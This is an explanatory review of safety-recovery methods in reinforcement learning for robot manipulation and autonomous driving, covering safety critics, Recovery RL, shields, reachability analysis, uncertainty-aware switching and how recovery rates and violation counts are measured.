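# Safety recovery in reinforcement learning for robotic manipulation and autonomous driving: methods, recovery rates and costs

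## What it means for a learning robot or car to recover

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score for what followed, and adjusts itself so that high scores become more frequent. Engineers use it to teach robot arms to insert plugs and cars to hold a lane, either in a simulator or on the real machine, where a bad trial can break something. One way to reduce this risk is safety recovery, in which a second behaviour takes over from the main controller when an accident seems close and brings the machine back to safety.

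### One car, one arm

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a two-seat electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, the first time anyone had driven a real car by deep reinforcement learning. The state, the information available to the controller at a given moment, was one forward camera image, the speed and the steering angle. The action, what the controller can set, was a steering angle and a target speed. The reward, or score, was forward speed. The policy, the rule that turns states into actions, was a small neural network. Each episode, or attempt, lasted until the human safety driver took the wheel. Since the reward stopped with the episode, the best-scoring policy was the one that got farthest before the driver had to step in.

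The same terms apply to a robot arm working at a table. Its state might be a camera image and the joint angles, its action might be a small movement of the gripper, and its reward might be a single point when the plug is in the socket. *SPEAR* (2026) describes a real arm that learned in episodes of 50 steps, with a person putting the object back by hand after each episode.

Reinforcement learning leads to accidents because a policy can discover better actions only by trying some that it does not yet rate highly. Kendall and colleagues added random noise to the car's commands and had to balance exploration against the safety driver's comfort, since larger swings covered more situations but were harder to anticipate. In *SPEAR*, a main failure during the arm's free exploration was contact with too much force, such as pushing hard against an object's handle. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna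 and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that tips over a milk carton while learning to take it out of a fridge. Somebody then has to clean up and fetch another carton before the robot can resume learning. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) identifies this reliance on people as the real bottleneck for many physical tasks, because data collection stops while the machine waits for help.

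Unsafe behavior can come from the reward as well as from noise. In a simulated task in *OopsieVerse* (2026), a robot had to place a plate on a counter and earned more reward the closer the plate was to its target. It learned to drop the plate, which is the quickest way to close the distance, and more training with that reward would only have made it drop the plate more reliably.

### Writing the limit down

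Someone has to decide in advance what counts as an accident, or "constraint violation". *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) leaves this decision to the user and lists broken objects, damage to the surroundings and entry into a forbidden part of the workspace as examples.

The usual formalism is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds a cost $C$, equal to 1 in a violating state and 0 elsewhere, and a ceiling $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ on how much of it the policy $\pi$ may be expected to run up:

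$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t}\, C(s_t)\Big] \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$$

The first sum is the return. The second has its own discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, which determines what the sum means. If a violation ends the episode and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$, the sum is either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of a violation, and a ceiling of 0.05 allows violations in 5% of episodes. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.9$, a certain crash 20 steps away contributes only about 0.12. The expected value is still a sensible way to rank dangers, but it is no longer the probability of a violation.

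*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, points out that a limit on total cost over an episode suits something like energy use but works badly when the target is zero accidents. Learning then either stalls or overshoots the limit, and it is hard to tell which of thousands of actions was to blame. A limit on each step reacts too late, because failing to brake incurs no cost until the moment of impact. The paper instead limits the expected future cost from every state the agent visits. A learned estimate of that cost is called a safety critic, and most of the systems in this field depend on one.

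### Penalties, corrections and hand-overs

The simplest way to pursue safety is to use a single policy and penalise it for damage. When the robot in *OopsieVerse* also lost reward for harming the plate, it learned to set the plate down gently. But the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Zhang and colleagues note that a small one may change nothing, while a large one can produce an agent that explores too little. Lagrangian methods remove some of this guesswork by adjusting the penalty during training. The algorithm maximises the return minus a multiplier $\lambda$ times the amount by which cost exceeds its limit. It raises $\lambda$ while the policy breaks the limit and lowers it once the cost falls below the limit. However, these methods constrain only the average cost and don't check each action before the motors execute it. Zhang and colleagues found that they rarely reach zero violations,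 even after training has converged.

Another family of methods corrects individual actions without changing the policy. A safety layer, for example, replaces a proposed action that violates the constraint with the closest one that satisfies it. If the policy outputs a steering value of 0.4 and the constraint permits at most 0.3, the car receives 0.3. The closest permitted action may still be a poor one, so task performance can suffer.

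Another approach is the hand-over, which trains a task policy only to do the job and a recovery policy only to reduce danger, and switches between them according to the predicted risk. Recovery RL, the subject of the next section, is the standard design. A recovery policy has the advantage that it can carry out a whole manoeuvre. Backing a gripper out from between two glasses, for example, may take a dozen movements, most of them away from the goal, and a rule that stays as close as possible to the task policy's chosen action is unlikely to find them. Zhang and colleagues object that recovery policies tend to be too cautious, and that the two policies can work against each other, one moving the agent into the danger zone and the other moving it out, until the agent is stuck at the edge.

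These families overlap. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) replaces a risky action with the one that its safety critic rates highest. A single replacement is a correction, but twenty in a row amount to a recovery policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts shields, action masks and recovery policies under a single heading. One of the methods compared in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses a weighted sum of a safe controller's action and a learned one's, with weights that shift as the danger changes, rather than switching between the two. The characteristic failures also occur on hardware. *SafeDojo* (2026) reports that, in trials on a real arm, competing methods hit obstacles, became too cautious once a filter was in place, or could not recover from an unsafe intermediate state.

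### Avoiding, regaining, repairing

In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) call the term "recovery" misleading because most methods described that way prevent failures. They would reserve true recovery for what happens after a failure, such as a robot adapting its movements to damage. Their own system, which backs a robot arm away from predicted failures, is prevention by that standard.

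Their distinction leaves out the case in between, such as a car that is already sliding sideways. The car may not have hit anything, so no violation has occurred, but its steering no longer has its usual effect and the driver has to regain control before doing anything else. "Recovery" can therefore mean avoiding a predicted violation, regaining control after losing it, or repairing the damage after a failure. Most recovery methods for robot arms and cars are of the first kind.

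The difference matters when comparing recovery rates. If a preventive method returns to safety after 95% of its interventions, some of those interventions will have been false alarms that count as successes even though the task policy would have stayed safe without help. A test that starts every run in a skid can include far fewer of these easy successes, so a 70% rate there may be more impressive. Repair is different again because the safety violation has already happened, and it still counts however well the system recovers.

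### Recoverable states and dead ends

A hand-over helps only if it comes in time. Take a car that approaches a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a wall too wide to steer around, with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s². The stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2\times 8} = 25\ \text{m}.$$

At 24 m the car has touched nothing and the cost $C$ is still 0, but the state is a dead end because even with full braking from that point, the car reaches the wall at 4 m/s. At 26 m the car can still recover if it brakes immediately. If the controller decides ten times a second, one more step at full speed carries the car 2 m, past the last point where braking can prevent a violation. Whether the car is safe at 26 m therefore depends on its next action, so a switch needs to evaluate the state and action together rather than the state alone.

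(Braking at 24 m is still well worth doing, since a crash at 4 m/s carries a twenty-fifth of the energy of one at 20 m/s. A cost that is either 0 or 1 gives no credit for that.)

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) precisely defines an irrecoverable state as one that is not itself a violation but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to one. The paper assumes that the violation then follows within some fixed number of steps, so a planner that looks far enough ahead can find every irrecoverable state. The assumption holds in the wall example, where a car that can no longer avoid the crash can delay it by at most just under 2.5 seconds, or 25 decisions. A planner that looks only ten decisions ahead will miss some irrecoverable states. Sue and colleagues don't need the assumption, because their critic estimates the whole future instead of a fixed number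 of steps. However, their guarantee assumes a perfect critic, and with a learned one they have to raise the switching threshold by hand to keep a margin.

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls a state viable if some policy, started there, stays safe forever. The states from which one given policy stays safe, its feasible set, can be much smaller than the set of recoverable states. For example, if a car can stop within 25 m but its recovery policy never learned to brake harder than 4 m/s² and needs 50 m, that policy will fail between 25 and 50 m from an obstacle, where a better policy could still stop in time. Kendall and colleagues write that the safety driver took over once their car had entered an "unrecoverable position", but the driver then steered it back to the middle of the lane, so the position was unrecoverable only for the network.

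Dead ends are common enough in traffic to distort statistics. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) edited pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, at the spot the vehicle was about to reach. With half a second of warning, braking at 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision in 16 to 28% of the scenes from one dataset and 23 to 31% from another, depending on the object, although no vehicle was going faster than 40 km/h. The wall formula accounts for most of this. A car covers $v/2$ metres in half a second and needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop, so above 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h, it cannot stop in time for a stationary object. Dead ends do not explain the poor results of the six driving models tested, all large networks that plan a path from camera images. Leaving out the dead-end scenes changed the models' improvement in safety by at most 0.2 percentage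 points, and even with two seconds of warning, the best result left 62% of the planned paths unsafe.

### From computed boundaries to learned resets

Control engineers were computing the boundary of the recoverable region before anyone tried to learn it. Reachability analysis finds the states from which a controller can always keep the system within its limits, even under the worst disturbance the model allows. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) let a small quadrotor learn freely inside that region and imposed the computed safe action at its boundary. The quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without crashing. But the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and the computation scales poorly with the number of state variables, so the method is hard to apply to controllers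 that work from camera images.

Shielding came from formal verification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a safety rule written in temporal logic and a coarse model of the environment, by solving a two-player game between the system and its surroundings. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or overrides an unsafe choice. In their example, a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before any sensor could register a fall. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observe that shields still typically assume knowledge of the dynamics that matter for safety. They propose a shield that works with a range of possible transition probabilities and guards against the worst case in that range.

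Eysenbach and colleagues did not use a model. They trained a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to return to the starting position. Before each forward action, the system checks the reset policy's value estimate, which gives the probability of a successful reset if success earns 1 and anything else 0. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the time to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the method reached the usual reward with half the manual resets, though somewhat more slowly.

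This method already has the parts of a modern recovery system: two policies and a learned risk estimate for choosing between them. Thananjeyan and colleagues objected that going all the way back to the start can be impractical or wasteful when a safe state is only a few centimetres away, so Recovery RL retreats only that far.

### What the studies count

The number of safety violations is the simplest measure, as long as the reader knows when they happened. *SEVI* (2026) counts unsafe events throughout a three-hour training session on a real robot but measures success over 50 runs of the finished policy, so the two figures describe different stages of learning.

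The recovery rate is the share of interventions, or of starts from unsafe states, that end back in safety. The false alarms described above inflate only the first of these denominators. A switch that triggers at the slightest doubt can therefore have an excellent recovery rate even though the task policy is rarely in control. For this reason, the recovery rate means little without the intervention rate, which is the share of steps or episodes in which the recovery behaviour is in control. *UniIntervene++* (2026) counts the steps under human control, which distinguishes short interventions from long ones, whereas counting episodes with any intervention would treat them alike.

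Finally, task success may or may not include safety. On four simulated household tasks in *OopsieVerse*, the robot model Gr00t completed the task in 73% of its attempts, but completed it safely in only 18% of all attempts.

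## Recovery RL: a task policy, a recovery policy and a switch

Thananjeyan and colleagues built Recovery RL from three learned parts: a task policy, a recovery policy, and a safety critic whose risk estimate determines which policy acts. Their journal article has 210 citations in Scopus, and many later systems keep the same layout but replace one part. For instance, *SEVI* changes the critic and the hand-over rule, and Li and colleagues estimate danger with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of a sequence of actions.

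### The safety critic and its precursor

The critic comes from SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues presented in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). It is a neural network that takes a state and a proposed action and returns a number between 0 and 1. With $C$ again standing for the 0-or-1 cost of a violation, the number should satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = C(s_t) + \big(1-C(s_t)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

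If the robot is already violating the constraint, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the expected value of the next state and action, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. The factor $1-C(s_t)$ removes everything after a violation, since the episode ends there, so the value can never exceed 1.

This is a Bellman equation: the same value function appears on both sides, one step apart. It lets the critic learn from single steps instead of whole episodes. Suppose that $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.8 and the critic estimates the risk of an arm movement at 0.10, but the movement leads to a state where it estimates the risk of the next action at 0.50. The right-hand side is then 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, so training pushes the first estimate up from 0.10 towards 0.40. Over many thousands of stored steps, high risk estimates spread backwards from the violation to the states that lead to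 it.

The superscript $\pi$ matters because the risk of an action depends on what controls the robot afterwards. For example, moving a gripper close to a glass is more dangerous if random movements follow than if careful ones do. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a critic trained on all of the robot's past behaviour, including its clumsy first attempts, may rate even cautious actions as unsafe. They therefore trained theirs on the behaviour of the policy with the critic's own filter switched on. Recovery RL's critic likewise estimates risk under the composite policy that actually runs, which uses the task policy most of the time and the recovery policy when the switch fires.

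SQRL filters the task policy's actions instead of using a recovery policy. At each step it samples several actions from the task policy, discards those whose risk, as estimated by a critic, exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest according to their probability under the task policy. If every action exceeds the threshold, it takes the least risky one. In the experiments, this action typically stabilised the robot, but the robot then missed most of the reward for the rest of the episode. The critic first learns on an easier task where failures are tolerable, and then filters the actions of a policy that is learning a harder task.

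In simulation, this reduced accidents but sometimes worsened task performance. When a five-fingered hand learned to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method tested, but a policy without the filter rotated it better. The threshold also controlled how much risk the policy took. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the policy took a long detour around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and the direct route between them at 0.2.

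Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the filter keeps risk below the threshold throughout training, under assumptions they make only for the proof, not the experiments. The critic must be exact, and the data from the first phase must cover every state and action encountered in the second. Every transition into failure must be either impossible or more likely than the threshold. Finally, every non-violating state must have at least one action that can lead to another non-violating state. A car heading towards a wall half a metre away at 20 m/s has no such action, so the last assumption excludes the dead ends that make recovery hard.

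The filter also chooses only among actions that the task policy is likely to propose. If that policy has learned to drive an arm straight at its target, every sampled action may move the arm toward an obstacle in the way. A separate recovery policy doesn't have this limitation. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier proposal, made by Hans and colleagues in 2008, that combined a learned "safety function" with a backup policy for bringing a plant out of a critical state.

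### Staged accidents before training

A critic needs examples of violations to learn to predict them, so Recovery RL starts with offline data, a set of recorded steps in which someone has caused violations on purpose. The recordings don't need to show how to do the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a person could gently tip a glass over, so that the robot can learn from the recording instead of by knocking a glass off the table.

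In the paper's own experiments, scripts did most of this work. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the simulated manipulation tasks, a simple controller guided the gripper towards the objects and added random noise to the commands once the gripper was close, which made it more likely to topple something. On the real robot, the scripts again started from random positions and guided the instrument towards the nearest obstacle.

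The critic and the recovery policy train on these recordings before the task policy takes its first step. Learning then continues on the robot, with the following loop at every time step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the risk of that action in the current state.
3. If the estimate is at or below the threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the robot executes the proposed action. If it is above, the robot executes an action from the recovery policy.
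4. The system stores what happened and updates the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic.

The state-action pairs above the threshold form the recovery set. The system does not test the recovery policy's action against the threshold, so it executes that action however risky it is. It repeats the threshold test for the task policy at every step, so the task policy can regain control after a single corrective movement.

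### When the switch fires

The discount factor and the threshold together determine how early the recovery policy takes over. In Navigation 1, one of the simulated tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues set them to 0.8 and 0.3. If a violation is certain to come $k$ steps after the current state, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation multiplies 1 by 0.8 a total of $k$ times, so a perfect critic returns $0.8^k$:

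| Steps until a certain violation | Critic's value | Above 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | yes |
| 2 | 0.640 | yes |
| 3 | 0.512 | yes |
| 4 | 0.410 | yes |
| 5 | 0.328 | yes |
| 6 | 0.262 | no |

The switch therefore triggers when a certain violation is five steps away, but not when it is six steps away. Less certain violations must be closer to trigger it. A violation on the next step triggers the switch if its probability exceeds 37.5%, because 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, while one four steps away must be at least 73% likely. A 41% chance of a collision on the next step and a certain collision in five steps receive the same value, 0.328, although the second leaves much more time to respond.

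Five steps can be enough for a slow gripper but are far too few for the car in the earlier wall example, which needed 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. The car covers 10 m in five steps at full speed, so with these settings the switch would fire no earlier than 10 m from the wall, and the car would still hit it at more than 15 m/s. To stop in time, the critic has to flag another full-speed step when the car is 26 m from the wall, because after that step even full braking ends in a collision 21 steps later. The value of that action is $0.8^{21}$, or less than 0.01. A discount factor of 0.95 would raise it to 0.34 and trigger the switch.

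Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic for several discount factors and found that a higher one gives earlier and more gradual warnings near obstacles. When it is too high, however, the estimated risk spreads across so much of the space that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart. They tuned both numbers separately for every task. The settings below are for the model-free version of the recovery policy, and the last column applies the worked example's arithmetic to each.

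| Task | Offline steps | Of these, with a violation | $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ | Certain violation triggers the switch from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 steps |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps |
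| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 steps |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

All seven warnings are short, so Recovery RL as tested suits systems that can stop or back away within a few decisions. None of the systems in these experiments has the momentum of a car.

### Relabelling the replaced action

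Replacing the task policy's actions creates a problem for its training. Suppose the task policy proposes moving an arm 1 cm to the right, towards a glass, and the recovery policy moves it 1 cm to the left instead. An ordinary learning algorithm would store the executed action, "left", with the reward that followed. The task policy would then learn about moving left but not about its own proposal. Its estimate of the value of "right" would stay the same, so it could keep proposing "right" indefinitely.

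Thananjeyan and colleagues solve this by storing each step twice. The record for the critic and the recovery policy contains the executed action and the cost, because these parts have to learn what movements really do. The record for the task policy contains the proposed action, the state that actually followed and the reward:

$$(s_t,\; a_t^{\text{task}},\; s_{t+1},\; r_t)$$

In the relabelled records, pushing right near the glass moves the arm left, as if the physics had changed. Since this brings the arm no closer to its target, the value of "right" falls and the task policy learns to propose something else. The reward doesn't penalise interventions themselves, so the task policy learns to stay out of the recovery set only to the extent that being there slows its progress.

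The effect is visible in the Maze task, which Thananjeyan and colleagues describe on their project page. The reward is the negative distance to a goal behind walls. Early in training, the task policy heads straight for the goal, the recovery policy turns it back before it reaches the wall, and the agent bounces back and forth. Later, the agent reaches the goal with occasional help from the recovery policy, and by the end of training it rarely triggers that policy.

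The altered physics also keep changing, because the critic and the recovery policy keep learning. A stored step may show an older recovery policy doing something near the glass that the current one would no longer do. *Recovery RL* argues in its supplement that the usual properties of the task policy's learning algorithm carry over if the critic and recovery policy stay fixed after pretraining, but it doesn't settle whether they do when both keep learning. The algorithm also has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from stored steps that another controller produced. *SafeExplorer* (2026) accepts relabelling for such algorithms but finds that it biases those that learn only from their own latest behaviour.

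### Model-free and model-based recovery

The recovery policy has a single aim, to make the critic's value as small as possible. Thananjeyan and colleagues built it in two ways.

The model-free recovery policy is a second neural network that maps a state directly to one action. During training, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the action would change the critic's value, then adjusts the network to lower that value. The network adds no random exploration to its output because a robot should not experiment during recovery.

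The model-based version plans. It first learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. For tasks with a few numerical inputs this is a group of five networks, and for camera images it is a network that compresses the image and predicts the next compressed state. At each recovery step the planner draws 400 candidate sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead. It adds up the critic's values along each predicted path:

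$$\sum_{i=0}^{H} Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(\hat{s}_{t+i}, a_{t+i})$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is a predicted state and $H$ is the planning horizon, which was 5 steps in the open navigation tasks, 10 in Image Maze and 15 in the rest. The planner keeps the 40 sequences with the lowest sums, draws new candidates around them and repeats this five times. The robot then carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new state if the switch is still on.

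Both versions did well in the navigation tasks, but planning was much better when a gripper had to pull a block out from among others. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. This is plausible, because the model-free network chooses actions that the critic rates as safe even when the rating is wrong, whereas planning sums estimates over 15 predicted states and so depends less on any one of them. They didn't test this explanation directly. They ran only the model-free version on the real robot, so this work has no hardware results for planning, the better version for manipulation.

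### Seven tasks and one ratio

Four of the six simulated tasks involve navigation. In Navigation 1, Navigation 2 and Maze, the agent receives its position as two coordinates and must reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. In Image Maze, which is shorter, the agent receives only an image. In Object Extraction, a gripper must grasp and lift a red block without tilting any object by 15 degrees or more. A harder version adds a second arm that swings through the workspace, and touching that arm is also a violation. In all six tasks, a violation ends the episode.

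The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose arms are somewhat imprecise because they are driven by cables. From one of two starting positions, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The policies received only an overhead image, reduced to 48 by 64 pixels. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained another network to detect contact from the motor currents and joint positions, so the collision counts for this robot depend on a learned classifier.

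The experiments compared Recovery RL with a learner that ignored safety and with five earlier safe-learning methods, including SQRL, a fixed penalty for violations, and a Lagrangian method with an adjustable penalty. Each of these five trains one policy for both the task and safety. All but the fixed penalty used the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL, so the comparison mostly tests how the methods use the critic's risk estimate.

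The measure was a ratio of successes to violations, accumulated from the start of online training, with 1 added to each count to avoid division by zero:

$$\frac{\text{task successes}+1}{\text{constraint violations}+1}$$

Thananjeyan and colleagues report a ratio 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in the simulated tasks, using ten seeds (repetitions from different random starting points). On the surgical robot, with three seeds, the ratio was 3 times that of the next best method.

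These multiples need some care because a single violation can halve a score: a method with 300 successes scores 301 with no violations and 150.5 with one. The ratio is least stable when violations are at or near zero, as they were for Recovery RL in the two open navigation tasks. The early preprint by Thananjeyan and colleagues used three seeds and gave a range of 2 to 80. It also reported a factor of 12 on the surgical robot, but for a different task, in which the instrument had to avoid an invisible zone instead of solid obstacles. On the robot, Recovery RL was compared only with the Lagrangian method and the learner without safety, and the latter never made progress from the harder starting position.

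The ratio also combines successes and violations, which a user would want to see separately. A robot that does nothing scores 1, which is higher than the score of a robot with 10 successes and 20 violations. Because the counts accumulate, a policy that had all its violations in the first hour can score the same as one that is still having them. In most tasks, Recovery RL also does well on the separate counts, with about as many successes as the best rival and fewer violations. The exception is Object Extraction with the moving arm, where it completed the task less often than the most successful method and had a better ratio because it had fewer violations.

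The ratio excludes violations that occurred before online training. On the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 offline steps contained a violation. These contacts were deliberate and controlled, but someone still had to press a delicate instrument against obstacles hundreds of times. The comparison with the Lagrangian method holds because that method had the same data. The learner without safety did not have this data, and neither did the fixed-penalty method in simulation, so for those two the ratio compares learning with staged violations to learning without them. The ratio also does not show how often the recovery policy was in control, and the paper gives no intervention rate.

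### Removing one part at a time

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing each in turn in Object Extraction. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task. This fits the reasoning behind relabelling, since a task policy that never learns what its proposed actions lead to will keep triggering the recovery policy.

Performance also dropped sharply without pretraining on the offline data. It dropped much less when the critic and the recovery policy were pretrained but not updated afterwards, so the offline data already contained most of the information about toppling blocks that they needed for this task. Continued learning could matter more in a task where the robot moves into unfamiliar regions.

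Having some offline data mattered more than having a lot of it. The main experiment used 20,000 offline steps, but the model-based version still performed well with 1,000 and got clearly worse only below that. Violations made up 1.8% of the full set. If the smaller set had the same mix, it contained only about 18 steps with a violation, few enough for a person to demonstrate by hand. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this on only one simulated task, with a few blocks and no camera images, and did not repeat the test on the surgical robot.

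With a fixed discount factor, Recovery RL also kept violations fairly low over a range of thresholds, while the penalty-based methods were highly sensitive to the size of the penalty. After tuning, the Lagrangian method's multiplier ranged from 10 to 5,000 across the tasks. Recovery RL's lower sensitivity is a practical advantage on hardware, where every wrong setting causes real collisions.

Another group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), tested Recovery RL on simulated cars without offline pretraining in *SafeRL-Kit*. The critic had only a warm-up period at the start, in which it learned but did not intervene. They also let episodes continue after a violation, because ending them made it too hard to learn to drive. Recovery RL had the highest average success rate of the five methods, 78%, but also the highest safety cost, which Zhang and colleagues suspect came from errors in the critic.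 With their discount factor of 0.99 and threshold of 0.1, an inevitable crash triggers the switch from as far as 229 steps ahead, compared with two to six steps in the original experiments. The critic therefore had to be accurate much further ahead, without any pretraining.

### Missed alarms and failed recoveries

Recovery RL can fail in two ways. The critic can fail to detect the danger, so that the task policy causes the violation while still in control, or the critic can detect it but the recovery policy fails to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues sorted the violations in their experiments into these two types. The figures below are the shares that occurred with the recovery policy already active, first for model-free and then for model-based recovery.

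| Task | Ten seeds | Earlier version, three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% / 86% | 94% / 94% |
| Object Extraction | 95% / 98% | 99% / 94% |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 55% / 27% | 94% / 83% |
| Image Maze | 72% / 58% | 19% / 17% |

On the surgical robot the share was zero, again from three runs.

These numbers measure the share of violations that happened during recovery, not the share of recoveries that succeeded. Suppose the switch fires 1,000 times, the recovery policy fails 19 times, and one more violation happens without an alarm. Then 19 of the 20 violations, or 95%, happen during recovery, and the recovery rate is 98.1%. If the switch fires only 20 times and the violations are the same, the share is still 95%, but the recovery rate is 5%. Calculating the recovery rate requires the number of interventions, which the paper does not give, so the most influential method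 in this field has no published recovery rate from its original experiments.

The shares help identify which part of the system failed. In Object Extraction, the critic almost always detected the danger before a block toppled, so the weakness was in the corrective movement that followed. On the surgical robot, every recorded violation happened while the critic rated the task policy's action as safe, so a better corrective movement would have prevented none of them. The obvious place to improve there was the estimation of risk from camera images.

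For two of the simulated tasks, the diagnosis depends on the version. With three seeds, the critic appeared to be the weak part in Image Maze, and the recovery policy in Object Extraction with the moving arm. With ten seeds, the recovery policy was involved in most of the Image Maze violations, and missed alarms made up nearly half or nearly three quarters of the moving-arm violations, depending on the type of recovery. Three runs evidently produce too few of these rare events to show which part to fix, which is a reason for caution about the surgical robot's zero.

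The switch can also activate too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues attribute such cases to the recovery policy because it was in control when the violation happened, even if no policy could have prevented it by then. They find it encouraging that the switch had usually activated, and suggest that it could call a human supervisor instead where a recovery policy is hard to learn. A supervisor would help if the recovery policy had chosen the wrong movement. But with a warning of four steps in Object Extraction, it may already have been too late to save some of the blocks, and the breakdown does not separate late warnings from wrong movements.

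## Intervening when the danger estimate is itself uncertain

A safety critic estimates the risk of every state and action, including those unlike anything in its training data. An estimated risk of 0.1 may be based on hundreds of similar movements that mostly ended well, or, in an unfamiliar situation, it may be an accident of how the network extrapolates. Recovery RL switches to its recovery policy based on the estimate alone, so it treats both cases the same way.

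The error can go either way. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) describes the more dangerous direction: a learner that has only ever visited safe states has no examples of things going wrong, so it can rate an untried action as safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) shows the opposite, a mistakenly pessimistic critic that triggered needless corrections. Those mistakes coincided with spikes in epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulates. (Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself, such as whether a plug sticks or slides on contact, and more data doesn't remove it.)

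Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, concluded that a learned risk estimate can be trusted only near its training data. Their robot called a human when a state was risky or unfamiliar. It measured unfamiliarity by training several copies of its policy and checking how much their proposed actions differed. In *SEVI*, published in October 2026, Shithil and Liu apply a similar rule to a robot that recovers without human help, and compute risk and unfamiliarity with a single network.

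### Four outputs instead of one

The critic in *SEVI* learns from the same kind of Bellman target as the critic in Recovery RL, a number $y$ between 0 and 1. *SEVI* first converts the target to a logit, $z=\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, which can be any real number. A risk of 0.5 becomes 0 and a risk of 0.2 becomes −1.39.

An ordinary critic would output one guess. This one treats $z$ as a draw from a bell curve whose mean and variance are both unknown, and it outputs four numbers that describe what they might be. The best guess for the mean is $m$. The strength of the evidence for that guess is $\nu$, which works roughly like a count of imaginary observations. The other two, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, describe the variance. This "evidential" output comes from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019). The predicted risk and the epistemic uncertainty follow directly:

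$$\hat{Q}_{\text{risk}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The term $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ is the expected noise. Dividing it by $\nu$ gives the uncertainty about the mean, so a larger $\nu$ narrows the estimate, just as averaging more measurements does. With $m=-1.39$, $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=1$, the risk is 0.20 for any $\nu$. When $\nu=2$, the uncertainty is 0.25, and one standard deviation either way gives risks of 0.13 to 0.29. When $\nu=0.5$, the uncertainty is 1.0 and the range widens to 0.08–0.40.

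Training adjusts all four numbers to make the observed targets likely. An extra penalty, $|z-m|(2\nu+\alpha)$, discourages high evidence values where the prediction is far from the target.

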